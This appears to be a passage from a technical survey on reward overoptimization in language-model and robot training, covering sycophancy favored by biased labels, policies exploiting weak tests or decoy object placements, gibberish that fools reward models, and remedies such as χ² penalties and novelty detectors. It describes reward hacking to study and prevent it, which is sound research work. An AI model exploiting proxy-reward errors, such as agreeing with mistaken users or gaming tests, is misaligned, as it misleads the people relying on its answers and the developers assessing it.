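In the earlier two-mode example, the worse mode grew from the first step. A KL penalty can slow that growth but not prevent it, because the penalty doesn't change the gap in scores. If the gap were 1 instead of 2, the worse mode's share would rise from 10% to 45% at λ = 2, and would still rise to 15% with a penalty four times as strong (λ = 0.5).

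The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a shift is useful or harmful. Moving a tenth of the probability from useless answers to agreement can add exactly as much KL divergence as moving it to correction. In the robot study, wrong-object failures under Robometer grew with KL divergence at every checkpoint. Training with other rewards moved policies about as far from the initial policy without increasing those failures.

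### Changing the scores or the starting point

The most direct remedy is to collect more of the comparisons that create the gap. Suppose ordinary annotators choose agreement over correction 60% of the time, and people who check the facts choose it 10% of the time. If the fact-checkers supply a fifth of the judgments on every pair with one answer of each kind, agreement wins 50% of the time overall and the gap disappears. Extra comparisons between two corrections would not close it. Luo and colleagues similarly recommend training robot reward models on failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Neither they nor Shapira and colleagues tested this remedy.

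Who labels the answers may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that annotators favor agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, since they may share the mistake in the prompt. A chatbot's users are in this position whenever they click to rate an answer. The conjecture is untested, but developers could check it by having a second group label the same answers.

If the labels can't change, developers can subtract a penalty from the overrated mode's reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, their agreement penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimized policy. So the penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not reduce the sycophancy already in the reference policy. They did not test the penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman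 in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

The penalty requires a detector that recognizes agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. A policy could also learn to evade the detector, for instance by using selective framing to support a false belief without stating it.

Closing the loophole means removing whatever gives the bad mode its score. Luo and colleagues did this for their robots by copying the simulator's final state, moving every object not named in the instruction back to where it started, and having Robometer score new images of the result. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward. In the affected stacking arrangement, this repaired reward (shown in the table) eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.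 A simpler rule, giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

The method requires a simulator that can undo part of an outcome. For a language model, the nearest equivalent might be removing the user's stated belief from the prompt before scoring the answer, but neither study tested this.

With code, developers can close the loophole by writing better tests. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for the 18 worst of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives. The larger test set has loopholes too, since 1.4% of the programs that passed it failed the original tests, so developers should run both sets.

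A developer could also make the bad mode rarer before optimization begins, perhaps by fine-tuning the reference policy on good corrections. In the example with a gap of 1, lowering the bad mode's starting share from 10% to 1% reduces its share at λ = 2 from 45% to 7%, but raising λ to about 4.4 would bring it back to 45%. The benefit lasts better when good and bad answers score the same, as with the weak code tests, because the ideal solution then keeps their starting ratio at every λ. None of these studies tested this remedy on its own.

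### Losing variety among good answers

Training can also make a policy give one good kind of answer almost every time, which researchers often call mode collapse. This looks like wrong mode selection because one mode takes over in both, but in mode collapse the reward has not overrated a worse mode.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns the same reward as a policy that gives a thousand different ones. With the penalty, the exact solution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which keeps their original proportions. Actual policies may be unable to represent that solution and may instead reach high accuracy by memorizing a few answers.

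His smallest example has 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and the nine whose first and last tokens match are correct. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot check the match directly, but it can succeed by repeating a single token. At λ = 5, the three sequences that repeat one token together have 97% of the probability, and at λ = 10 one of them alone has 97%. The exact solution would have given the other six correct sequences about 49%.

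Accuracy on a single sample rises in this example, so a check for wrong answers wouldn't detect a problem. The loss of variety becomes a problem when people draw many samples and need at least one to solve a hard problem. But when the policy is this limited, increasing variety also reduces accuracy. A policy from the same class, trained to cover all the correct sequences, was right only about 39% of the time.

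Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, point to another possible cause besides limited capacity, the training process itself. In their simplified model, the push on an outcome equals its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the remaining answers are wrong. If a good answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, both good answers have an advantage of 0.5. Their pushes are then 0.15 and 0.10, so the more common answer pulls further ahead although it is no better.

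The usual KL penalty offers limited protection against losing good answers because it averages over the new policy's answers, which rarely include the ones that have disappeared. If a reference policy splits its answers evenly between two good modes and the new policy gives one of them 1% of the time, the penalized divergence is 0.64 nats. Reducing that mode to once in 10,000 answers raises the divergence only to 0.69. The divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference policy's answers, rises from 1.6 to 3.9 nats.

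Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, observed a related problem in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, whose training reward kept rising while its score on a separate competition fell. When they resumed training from its best checkpoint, penalty coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped further improvement. They attribute the decline to the model losing solution methods that would have worked on new problems. The reward checked for correct answers throughout, so this failure is closer to overfitting than to an error in the reward.

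The remedies reflect the difference in cause. Huang and colleagues add one correct answer from the reference policy to each training group, which keeps older methods in use. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its frequency, so that the policy learns to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. Neither remedy corrects a faulty score. If agreement earns a reward of 3 and correction earns 2, the second remedy produces a policy that agrees 60% of the time. This policy is more varied than one that always agrees, but it still favors the wrong answer.

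## Reward errors on unfamiliar outputs

A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still score badly the answers that optimization produces. Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy on held-out comparisons guarantees little once the policy starts producing responses that those comparisons rarely or never contain. The reward model has to extrapolate to score such responses.

An invented example shows that bad extrapolation alone can make true reward rise and then fall. Suppose responses differ only in their level of detail, x, which under the reference policy is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. True reward is x − x²/4, so detail helps up to x = 2 and hurts after that. The reward model can only learn a straight line, and the line that best fits the reference policy's responses is x − 1/4. Its correlation with true reward is 0.94. Optimizing it at strength λ raises the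 average of x to λ, at a KL divergence of λ²/2, and changes true reward by

λ − λ²/4

True reward peaks at a KL divergence of 2 nats and returns to its starting value at 8 nats. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in true reward is d(√2 − d/2), the same form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n.

More comparisons of the reference policy's responses would not help, because the line already fits those responses as well as any line can. Refitting it to responses at the peak would give a slope of zero, and optimization would stop there. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues more generally that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the reference policy's responses is usually not the best fit for the optimized policy's responses.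 Standard training may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data. A more flexible reward model could learn the curve, but only where it has data.

### Rare, absent or meaningless

An output can be unfamiliar because the reference policy rarely produces it, because the reward model's training data contain nothing like it, or because it is not meaningful language. These properties often occur together, but not always. Many public reward models are trained on answers from several language models, so their data may include many polished answers that a small policy almost never writes. Conversely, a policy's most common answer may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data if the prompt concerns a subject that the annotators never saw. A grammatical answer can also be both rare under the reference policy and missing from the reward model's data.

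KL divergence from the reference policy measures only the first property. The difference between rare and absent responses also matters in theory. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the reward error by the training error times a coverage factor. This factor grows as the policy favors responses that are rare in the training data, and it is infinite if the data could never contain them. Language models give every string some probability, but a finite dataset can contain no examples of a rare kind of response.

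### Meaningless text with high scores

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested two public reward models with 8 billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2. The paper tried two sets of text that any reader would recognize as gibberish on each model, and in every set at least 92.9% of the texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With the Llama version, the average scores were 33.6 and 43.8 for the two sets and 17.5 for GPT-5's answers.

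Random strings of tokens, however, scored badly, averaging −3.4 with one reward model and −7.9 with the other, and at most 1% of them outscored GPT-5. Meaningless text therefore doesn't earn a high score just by being unfamiliar. The danger comes from the high-scoring exceptions that a strong search can find.

The study does not test whether ordinary training would find these outputs. It searched outside natural language with no KL penalty, whereas an ordinary policy starts from fluent answers and learns only from responses it samples. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token string a one-in-a-thousand chance, making that string the usual answer would require a KL divergence of about 690 nats from the reference policy. That is more than three times the divergence at which true reward collapsed in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The policy could get there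 gradually, but only if the intermediate steps also raised its score.

Ordinary training can produce simpler degenerate outputs, as with the mathematics policy that learned to give the same opening sentence every time. The gibberish result is evidence that extreme errors exist, but it doesn't show that they cause the declines in the usual overoptimization curves.

### Whether error grows with unfamiliarity

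If unfamiliar outputs are the problem, the reward model should make more mistakes on them, and fresh labels on the policy's current outputs should reduce those mistakes. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the first prediction in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They collected a policy's responses throughout reinforcement learning and called a response supported if every token was a plausible next token according to the reward model's training data. They then paired each response with one from the initial policy and checked whether the proxy reward model and a larger gold model preferred the same one.

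The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about the same rate as on its ordinary test set. It agreed on only 58.10% of the pairs with unsupported responses, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Unsupported responses also became more common during training.

Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. Optimization favors responses that the proxy overrates, so later responses are both less familiar and more likely to have been selected because of the proxy's errors. A cleaner test would compare familiar and unfamiliar responses from the same checkpoint with the same proxy reward. The proxy also misranked about a quarter of the familiar pairs, so optimization could exploit many errors even on familiar responses.

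The experiment by Wolf and colleagues is relevant to both predictions. They compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards as well as the averages. In every round of retraining, the two distributions moved apart at large KL divergence, and they did so fastest in the first round, when the reward model had seen only the reference policy's responses. Fresh labels narrowed the gap between average proxy and gold reward from round to round. Training on a mixture of comparisons from all rounds worked slightly better than training on the same number from the latest round alone, so older comparisons are still worth keeping.

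If a reward model improves after its original annotators label the policy's current outputs, that points to bad extrapolation. New labels from those annotators will not fix a bias the model learned from them, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user, because the labels will contain the same bias. An improvement that requires different annotators therefore points to an error in the original labels.

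Reward error does not have to grow as a policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Across 25,600 of the model's own answers per run, the gap between average reward and accuracy stayed flat, and average reward never exceeded accuracy.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the reverse of the expected pattern in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They used DPO to train three versions of a policy, each kept near its starting point to a different degree, and then optimized each against the average of three reward models. The most restricted version had the most reward hacking by their measure, although its responses were closest to the reward models' training data. This is weak evidence because three results fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and the gap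 they measured between proxy and true reward was negative for most of the training.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* describes a way to penalize unfamiliar answers in best-of-n. It reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for exploring situations it can't yet predict. The method has four steps:

1. Sample ordinary responses from the language model and run them through the reward model, recording its internal activations at one layer.
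2. Train a second, usually smaller network to predict those activations from the text.
3. For each new candidate answer, measure the squared error of the prediction. The error should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy reward, and return the answer with the highest adjusted score.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to n = 512 candidates per question. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

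| Test | Proxy reward alone | Proxy reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the best accuracy by 3.3 points. On the two harder tests, however, using the penalty alone to choose the most typical answer worked better than choosing the answer with the highest reward score, with or without the penalty. The gains on those tests came from selecting typical answers, so they are not evidence that the penalty identified the reward model's errors.

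Part of the penalty's benefit probably comes from formatting. The long wrong answer mentioned earlier, which ignored the required format, ranked first of 1,000 by proxy reward and 996th after the penalty. A short correct answer to another question, in the right format, rose from 976th to first. The paper suggests that the wrong answer looked unfamiliar because it lacked the required format. Formatting might also explain why accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell to 1.7%. Many of its questions offer only a few choices, so a model that reasoned badly but formatted its answers correctly should score higher.

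Larger predictors matched the reward model's activations more closely but gave lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well. Predicting the activations of a random network, the more traditional technique, was much less effective, with an accuracy of at most 74.9% at n = 512 on GSM8K. The detector learns from the policy's own samples, so it measures what is rare for the policy and can miss an answer that the policy gives often but the reward model's data never covered.

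### Keeping the policy where the reward model has data

Dai and colleagues keep the reward model's original language output alongside its scoring output. They train the model to predict both annotators' choices and the next token in the responses those annotators judged. The next-token predictions then indicate whether the training data support a given continuation.

During reinforcement learning, PPO uses a separate network to estimate how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn. Dai and colleagues set this network's training target to the lowest possible value after an unsupported token and keep the usual target after a supported one. PPO learns to avoid tokens that lead to low estimates, so the policy gradually stops producing unsupported responses. The proxy's ranking of supported responses stays the same.

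They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter policy, using proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Gold reward kept rising with all three proxies, while most of the five comparison methods overoptimized. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low with the new method and rose sharply when the other methods overoptimized.

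Earlier results with KL penalties were hard to interpret because the policy had also moved less. Here the policy moved farther from its starting point than KL-penalized policies whose gold reward had already begun to fall, yet its own gold reward did not fall. In this setup, much of the decline seems to have come from producing outputs unlike the reward model's training data, rather than from distance itself. But as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both provided the labels and judged the results, so the experiment could not reveal any preference inherited from the labels.

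Dai and colleagues prove that the idealized method improves the policy until it reaches the supported policy that scores highest under the reward model. The theorem doesn't guarantee a gain in true reward. They acknowledge that the method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that the reward model may be unreliable on every response to some prompts.

Checking support token by token also has weaknesses. A correction far longer than any in the data can pass because each next word is plausible. A single unusual but correct term, however, makes the whole response count as unsupported. If the check wrongly rejects one token in a thousand, a good answer of 500 tokens has a 39% chance of being marked unsupported.

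### Updating the reward model during training

Fresh labels are expensive, so some methods update the reward model without them. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. The weight of a comparison is

(current probability of A × current probability of B) / (original probability of A × original probability of B)

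They retrain the reward model with these weights, compute the KL penalty against the current policy instead of the original one, and continue training. For a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarizes Reddit posts, three such stages raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%.

Reweighting may have contributed little to this gain. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point for the KL penalty, with no change to the reward model, raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. The weights were also raised to the power of 0.001 to keep them from varying too much. A pair of responses that has become e^100 times less likely then keeps about 90% of its weight, so the reward model was retrained on almost the same distribution of data as before. The weights had their full effect only in a toy problem, where the method restored the reward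 model's accuracy near the current policy.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model after every training step with information from the policy itself. Their method, R2M, works as follows:

1. When the policy writes a response, R2M records the policy's internal activations.
2. An added module combines these activations with the reward model's own representation of the response, and the activations gain influence as training proceeds.
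3. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the first as preferred to the second.
4. It trains the added module and the scoring layer on these pairs, with an extra term that spreads the scores apart. The rest of the reward model stays fixed.

The table compares versions of the method under RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The dialogue results, which are corrected for length, are for a policy with 8 billion parameters, and the summarization results are for one with 2.8 billion.

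| Reward model | Dialogue win rate | Summarization win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Extra training on labeled pairs beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Policy activations added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The full method clearly helped, and it needed both the activations and the updates. It is less clear whether the method corrected errors on unfamiliar outputs, because Huang and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set, not on the policy's new responses. On that test set, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in the dialogue experiment.

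How R2M makes its training pairs is also a reason for doubt. If strange text gets the highest score in a group, R2M labels it as the preferred response, and training then widens its lead. New activations could change the ranking before that happens, but R2M has no step, such as collecting fresh labels, that checks the ranking against human judgment.

### Familiar errors and good new answers

A novelty detector probably won't help when the proxy overrates a familiar answer. In the Great Wall example, agreement and correction each make up about half of the reference policy's answers. A detector trained on those answers should rate both as equally familiar and lower their scores by the same amount. The difference between the scores then stays the same, so agreement takes over as quickly as it would without the detector.

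Novelty penalties are a less specific remedy when the errors occur within one kind of answer. The long wrong answer that fell to 996th place is a case of within-mode exploitation, and the detector probably caught it because of its format. Novelty penalties can therefore reduce such exploitation when it makes an answer look unusual, but they are unlikely to catch a false statement written in the usual style.

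A novelty penalty can also suppress better answers. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses are corrections and 90% are agreements, and the proxy rightly scores corrections 1 point higher. Without a penalty, corrections grow to 45% of responses by λ = 2. Now suppose a penalty subtracts half the logarithm of 1/frequency from each score, where frequency is how often the reference policy gives that kind of answer. Corrections lose 1.15 points and agreements lose 0.05, so agreements now score slightly higher. Corrections then shrink to 8% by λ = 2, so the penalty has caused wrong mode selection.

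*From Curiosity to Caution* provides the closest evidence of such harm, in an experiment that varied the penalty's weight. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% when the penalty had 80% of the weight, then fell to 79.8% when it had all the weight. The penalty may have rejected some good but unusual answers, but using it alone also discards useful information from the reward model, which could also explain the drop. Overall accuracy can't separate these effects, so researchers would need to count the questions that the unpenalized method answered correctly but the penalized method got wrong.

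That count would be most informative on problems the policy rarely solves, where a correct answer is more likely to look unusual. The count may also depend on the detector. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the best one varied from case to case. It did not test any of them during reinforcement learning, when a policy can learn which errors the detector misses.

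## Limits on optimization strength: sample counts, KL penalties and pessimism

The most direct response to overoptimization is to optimize less. Developers can sample fewer responses, strengthen the KL penalty, stop training early, or choose among candidates more cautiously. Wang and colleagues classify such measures as remedies for small proxy errors that strong optimization amplifies. Developers can use them without knowing why the proxy is wrong, so an improvement is weak evidence about the cause. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, for example, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. Some of these measures lose much less of the possible gain than others.

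### How many draws are too many

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how far best-of-n can fall short of a better policy on a given prompt. The answer depends mainly on the reward error, ε, and the coverage coefficient, C. The reward error is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses. The coverage coefficient is the average, over responses from the better policy, of each response's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. A higher C means poorer coverage, because the better policy relies more on responses that the reference policy seldom gives. If the better policy keeps the best tenth of the reference policy's responses and drops the rest, C is 10.

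If true reward lies between 0 and R, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε) / n + ε√n

As n increases, the loss from not having drawn a good enough answer falls, while the loss from reward errors grows. Best-of-n can make any response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reward model's average squared error is ε² under the reference policy, it is therefore at most nε² on the responses that best-of-n returns, and the average error on those responses is at most ε√n.

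The table ignores the constant and uses C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R = 1.

| Draws (n) | Loss from missing good answers | Loss from reward errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best n is about 440. By 10,000 draws, the bound allows the loss of the entire reward range, and nearly that much can be lost even with a reward model that looks excellent. Suppose the model scores every response perfectly, except that it gives its top score to one worthless response in 10,000. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01, yet best-of-n returns a worthless response 4% of the time at n = 440 and 63% of the time at n = 10,000.

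Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than ε√C, which is about 0.03 in this example. In general, tuning n cannot close the gap between 0.31 and 0.03. Halving the reward error halves the best attainable shortfall but reduces the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n by only about 37%.

Best-of-n does much better when the better policy makes no single response much more likely. If it makes no response more than 10 times as likely, the bound becomes e^(−n/10) + 0.01√n, which is about 0.08 at 50 draws. The 0.31 figure applies when the average ratio is 10 but some responses have far larger ratios.

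These guarantees are informative only if the reward model is accurate on common responses. If it overrates a tenth of them by 0.5, ε is 0.16 and the best attainable shortfall is about 0.5, half the reward range. An overrated mode that is already common can easily produce an error this large.

### A penalty that limits how much any response can gain

In best-of-n, the same number controls how widely the method searches and how strongly it optimizes. Huang and colleagues separate the two by replacing the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence, which averages the squared change in each response's relative probability. The exact solution is

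new probability = reference probability × max(0, (proxy reward − t) / τ)

where the threshold t makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below t never appear, and above t the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. The algorithm approximates this distribution without training:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the t at which the average weight, max(0, (score − t) / τ), equals 1.
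3. Go through the responses one at a time, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − t) / τ.
4. Return the first accepted response, or one extra draw if none is accepted.

Increasing the sample count n brings the output closer to a target distribution but does not change that target. Under the target distribution, no response is more than R/τ + 1 times as likely as before.

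The χ² and KL penalties are almost equal for small changes but differ greatly for large ones. Suppose ordinary responses all score about 0, one overrated response in 10,000 scores 1, and τ is 0.1. The χ² solution makes the overrated response 11 times as likely, so it appears about 0.1% of the time. The KL solution multiplies its weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it appears 69% of the time.

Penalizing the χ² divergence is a form of pessimism. By the same argument that gave ε√n, a policy's average reward error is at most ε times the square root of its coverage coefficient. The χ² divergence rises with that coefficient, so the penalty lowers a policy's estimated reward more when the proxy's possible overestimate is larger.

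With τ set to about ε/√C, the method matches the best attainable rate up to a constant. In the example, this means τ ≈ 0.003 and, keeping the logarithm in the formula, about 3,300 draws. Developers rarely know ε or C, so they have to tune τ. The guarantee is also only a lower bound on true reward, which can still decline toward that bound as n grows.

Huang and colleagues compared the χ² method with best-of-n on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and competition mathematics (MATH). They used correctness as the true reward. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 draws. Each cell lists the result for the χ² method first, then the result for best-of-n.

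| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9, −5.6 | −0.7, −5.6 | 3.4, 3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 5.6, 4.1 | 14.3, 7.6 | 18.4, 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 12.0, 12.1 | 24.5, 25.4 | 41.5, 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4, 13.1 | 21.1, 16.2 | 26.7, 21.7 |

The χ² method has the higher average in eight of the twelve cells, but the margins of error overlap in every cell except OASST on GSM8K, where it avoided a loss and left accuracy about unchanged. The comparison also gives the χ² method an advantage, because the researchers chose its best τ but did not tune n for best-of-n. They suspect that the differences are small because these answers are either right or wrong. The ideal policy then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and best-of-n already does well in that case.

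Caution limits improvement when the proxy is reliable. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found in *Best-of-Tails* that the χ² method stopped improving early on similar tests, while best-of-n kept improving before it declined. Their own method chooses a penalty between KL and χ² for each prompt. It uses the top √n scores to estimate how crowded the responses are near the maximum. The penalty moves toward χ² when they are crowded and toward KL when they are sparse, because excellent answers may then be rare enough to need aggressive selection.

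The choice of penalty strongly affects how much weight high-scoring responses get. With τ = 0.1, a response scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under KL, 2.9 times halfway between the two penalties, and 1.8 times under χ². Hsu and colleagues report that their method peaks higher than the χ² method and shows no late decline. But it uses only proxy scores, so it cannot distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare overrated one. They also acknowledge that a score distribution with several peaks can distort the estimate. Prompts that allow several kinds of answer may well produce such distributions.

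### Four shapes of the true-reward curve

Anyone who sets a fixed limit on optimization strength assumes that true reward gets worse beyond it. Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true reward can change as optimization gets stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking), or keep falling.

For best-of-n, the shape depends on how true reward changes along the proxy's ranking. Let u be the fraction of reference responses that score no higher than a given response, and let r(u) be the average true reward at that point in the ranking. The slope of expected true reward as n increases is

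∫ r′(u) × uⁿ × log(1/u) du

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. As n grows, the factor uⁿ shifts weight toward the top of the ranking. If true reward rises with u and then falls, the slope can change from positive to negative only once, so the curve has at most one peak.

Best-of-n does not guarantee the single turning point that Khalaf and colleagues claim, either. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy and for the top 0.001%, and 0 for all others. Expected true reward rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.92 at n = 5, falls to 0.01 at n = 1,000, and rises again to nearly 1 at n = 1,000,000. A single peak is guaranteed only if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

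They also try to predict the shape of the curve from whether true reward is rising or falling at each end of the ranking. The top end determines what happens at very large n, but the bottom end is a poor guide to the start of the curve, because even a single draw can come from anywhere in the ranking. If true reward rises over only the lowest tenth of the ranking and falls at the same rate over the rest, best-of-n lowers true reward from the start.

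The fall-and-rise shape is a problem for the advice to optimize less. In the earlier example, where agreements always score 1 and only 1% of corrections score higher, best-of-7 agrees with the mistaken user 96% of the time. Agreement falls back to 50% at about 140 draws and is below 1% at 1,000. A developer who tested only small values of n would conclude that the reward model was useless.

HedgeTune, the stopping method from the same paper, requires a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to positions in the ranking, calculates the slope of true reward at a given n, and searches numerically for the n where that slope is zero. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which chooses among n candidates with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy). In that case, it holds n fixed and searches for the best λ.

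In a synthetic test, the proxy ranked 60,000 responses correctly except for the top 5%, whose order it reversed. Tuned soft best-of-n got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws up. The researchers also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Where a proxy disagreed with true reward throughout, the best λ was zero, which means sampling from the reference policy.

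Developers who have these data can calculate expected true reward at every n and choose the n where it is highest, even if the curve has more than one peak. They could also label the same responses by mode to see whether the proxy overrates a particular kind of answer. If it does, they could correct the proxy's scores rather than only stopping early.

### When rare errors can be enormous

The χ² penalty limits how much more likely a response can become, but a small increase can still matter if the error is huge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the KL penalty can fail completely in this case when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

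The argument uses a policy that leaves nearly all answers alone but raises the probability of exceeding some large proxy reward x to 10/x. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, because the extra answers each score more than x. The table shows the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the original probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, and for a light tail, where it is e^(−x).

| x | New chance of exceeding x | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
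|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain shrinks toward zero. The policy can reach an average gain of 1,000 or 1,000,000 in the same way, so no KL budget limits proxy reward. True reward hardly changes, because almost every answer is the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly.

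The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, training would more likely increase both proxy reward and KL divergence. They consider the failure more likely if developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected true reward without limit. This agrees with the earlier result that independent noise cancels out of the KL-penalized solution. The noise cancels only if the average of e^(λ × noise) is finite, and for heavy-tailed noise that average is infinite.

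Heavy-tailed noise can thus make true reward fall even when the noise is unrelated to quality. Suppose true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except that one response in a thousand gets an enormous bonus. The bonuses vary so much that, among the responses that get one, quality barely affects which scores highest. Best-of-10 sampling then raises average true reward by 1.5, best-of-100 by 2.3, best-of-1,000 by 1.2 and best-of-10,000 by almost nothing.

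In this example, true reward falls back to the reference policy's level but no lower, because at worst the choice is random with respect to quality. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, true reward fell below its starting level, which selection on independent noise alone cannot explain, however heavy-tailed the noise is.

Even light-tailed errors can keep true reward from rising indefinitely if they depend on true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true reward is again standard normal. The proxy has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of average, and is exact for all others. The highest proxy scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers. As the score required for selection rises, the average true reward of the selected answers approaches 1 (the paper incorrectly gives 0), whereas with independent errors it would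 grow without limit.

### Measurements of reward tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether its scores for random strings of tokens were too, but the smaller model's looked normal. The researchers then searched for high-scoring strings. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but it was very improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

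Since these reward models appeared light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suggested that ordinary overoptimization comes from errors that depend on quality. They could not rule out heavier tails in parts of the space they had not searched. The later gibberish study found much larger exceptions in newer reward models, but the gibberish strings are extremely improbable, so the study does not show that a policy could exploit them at low KL divergence.

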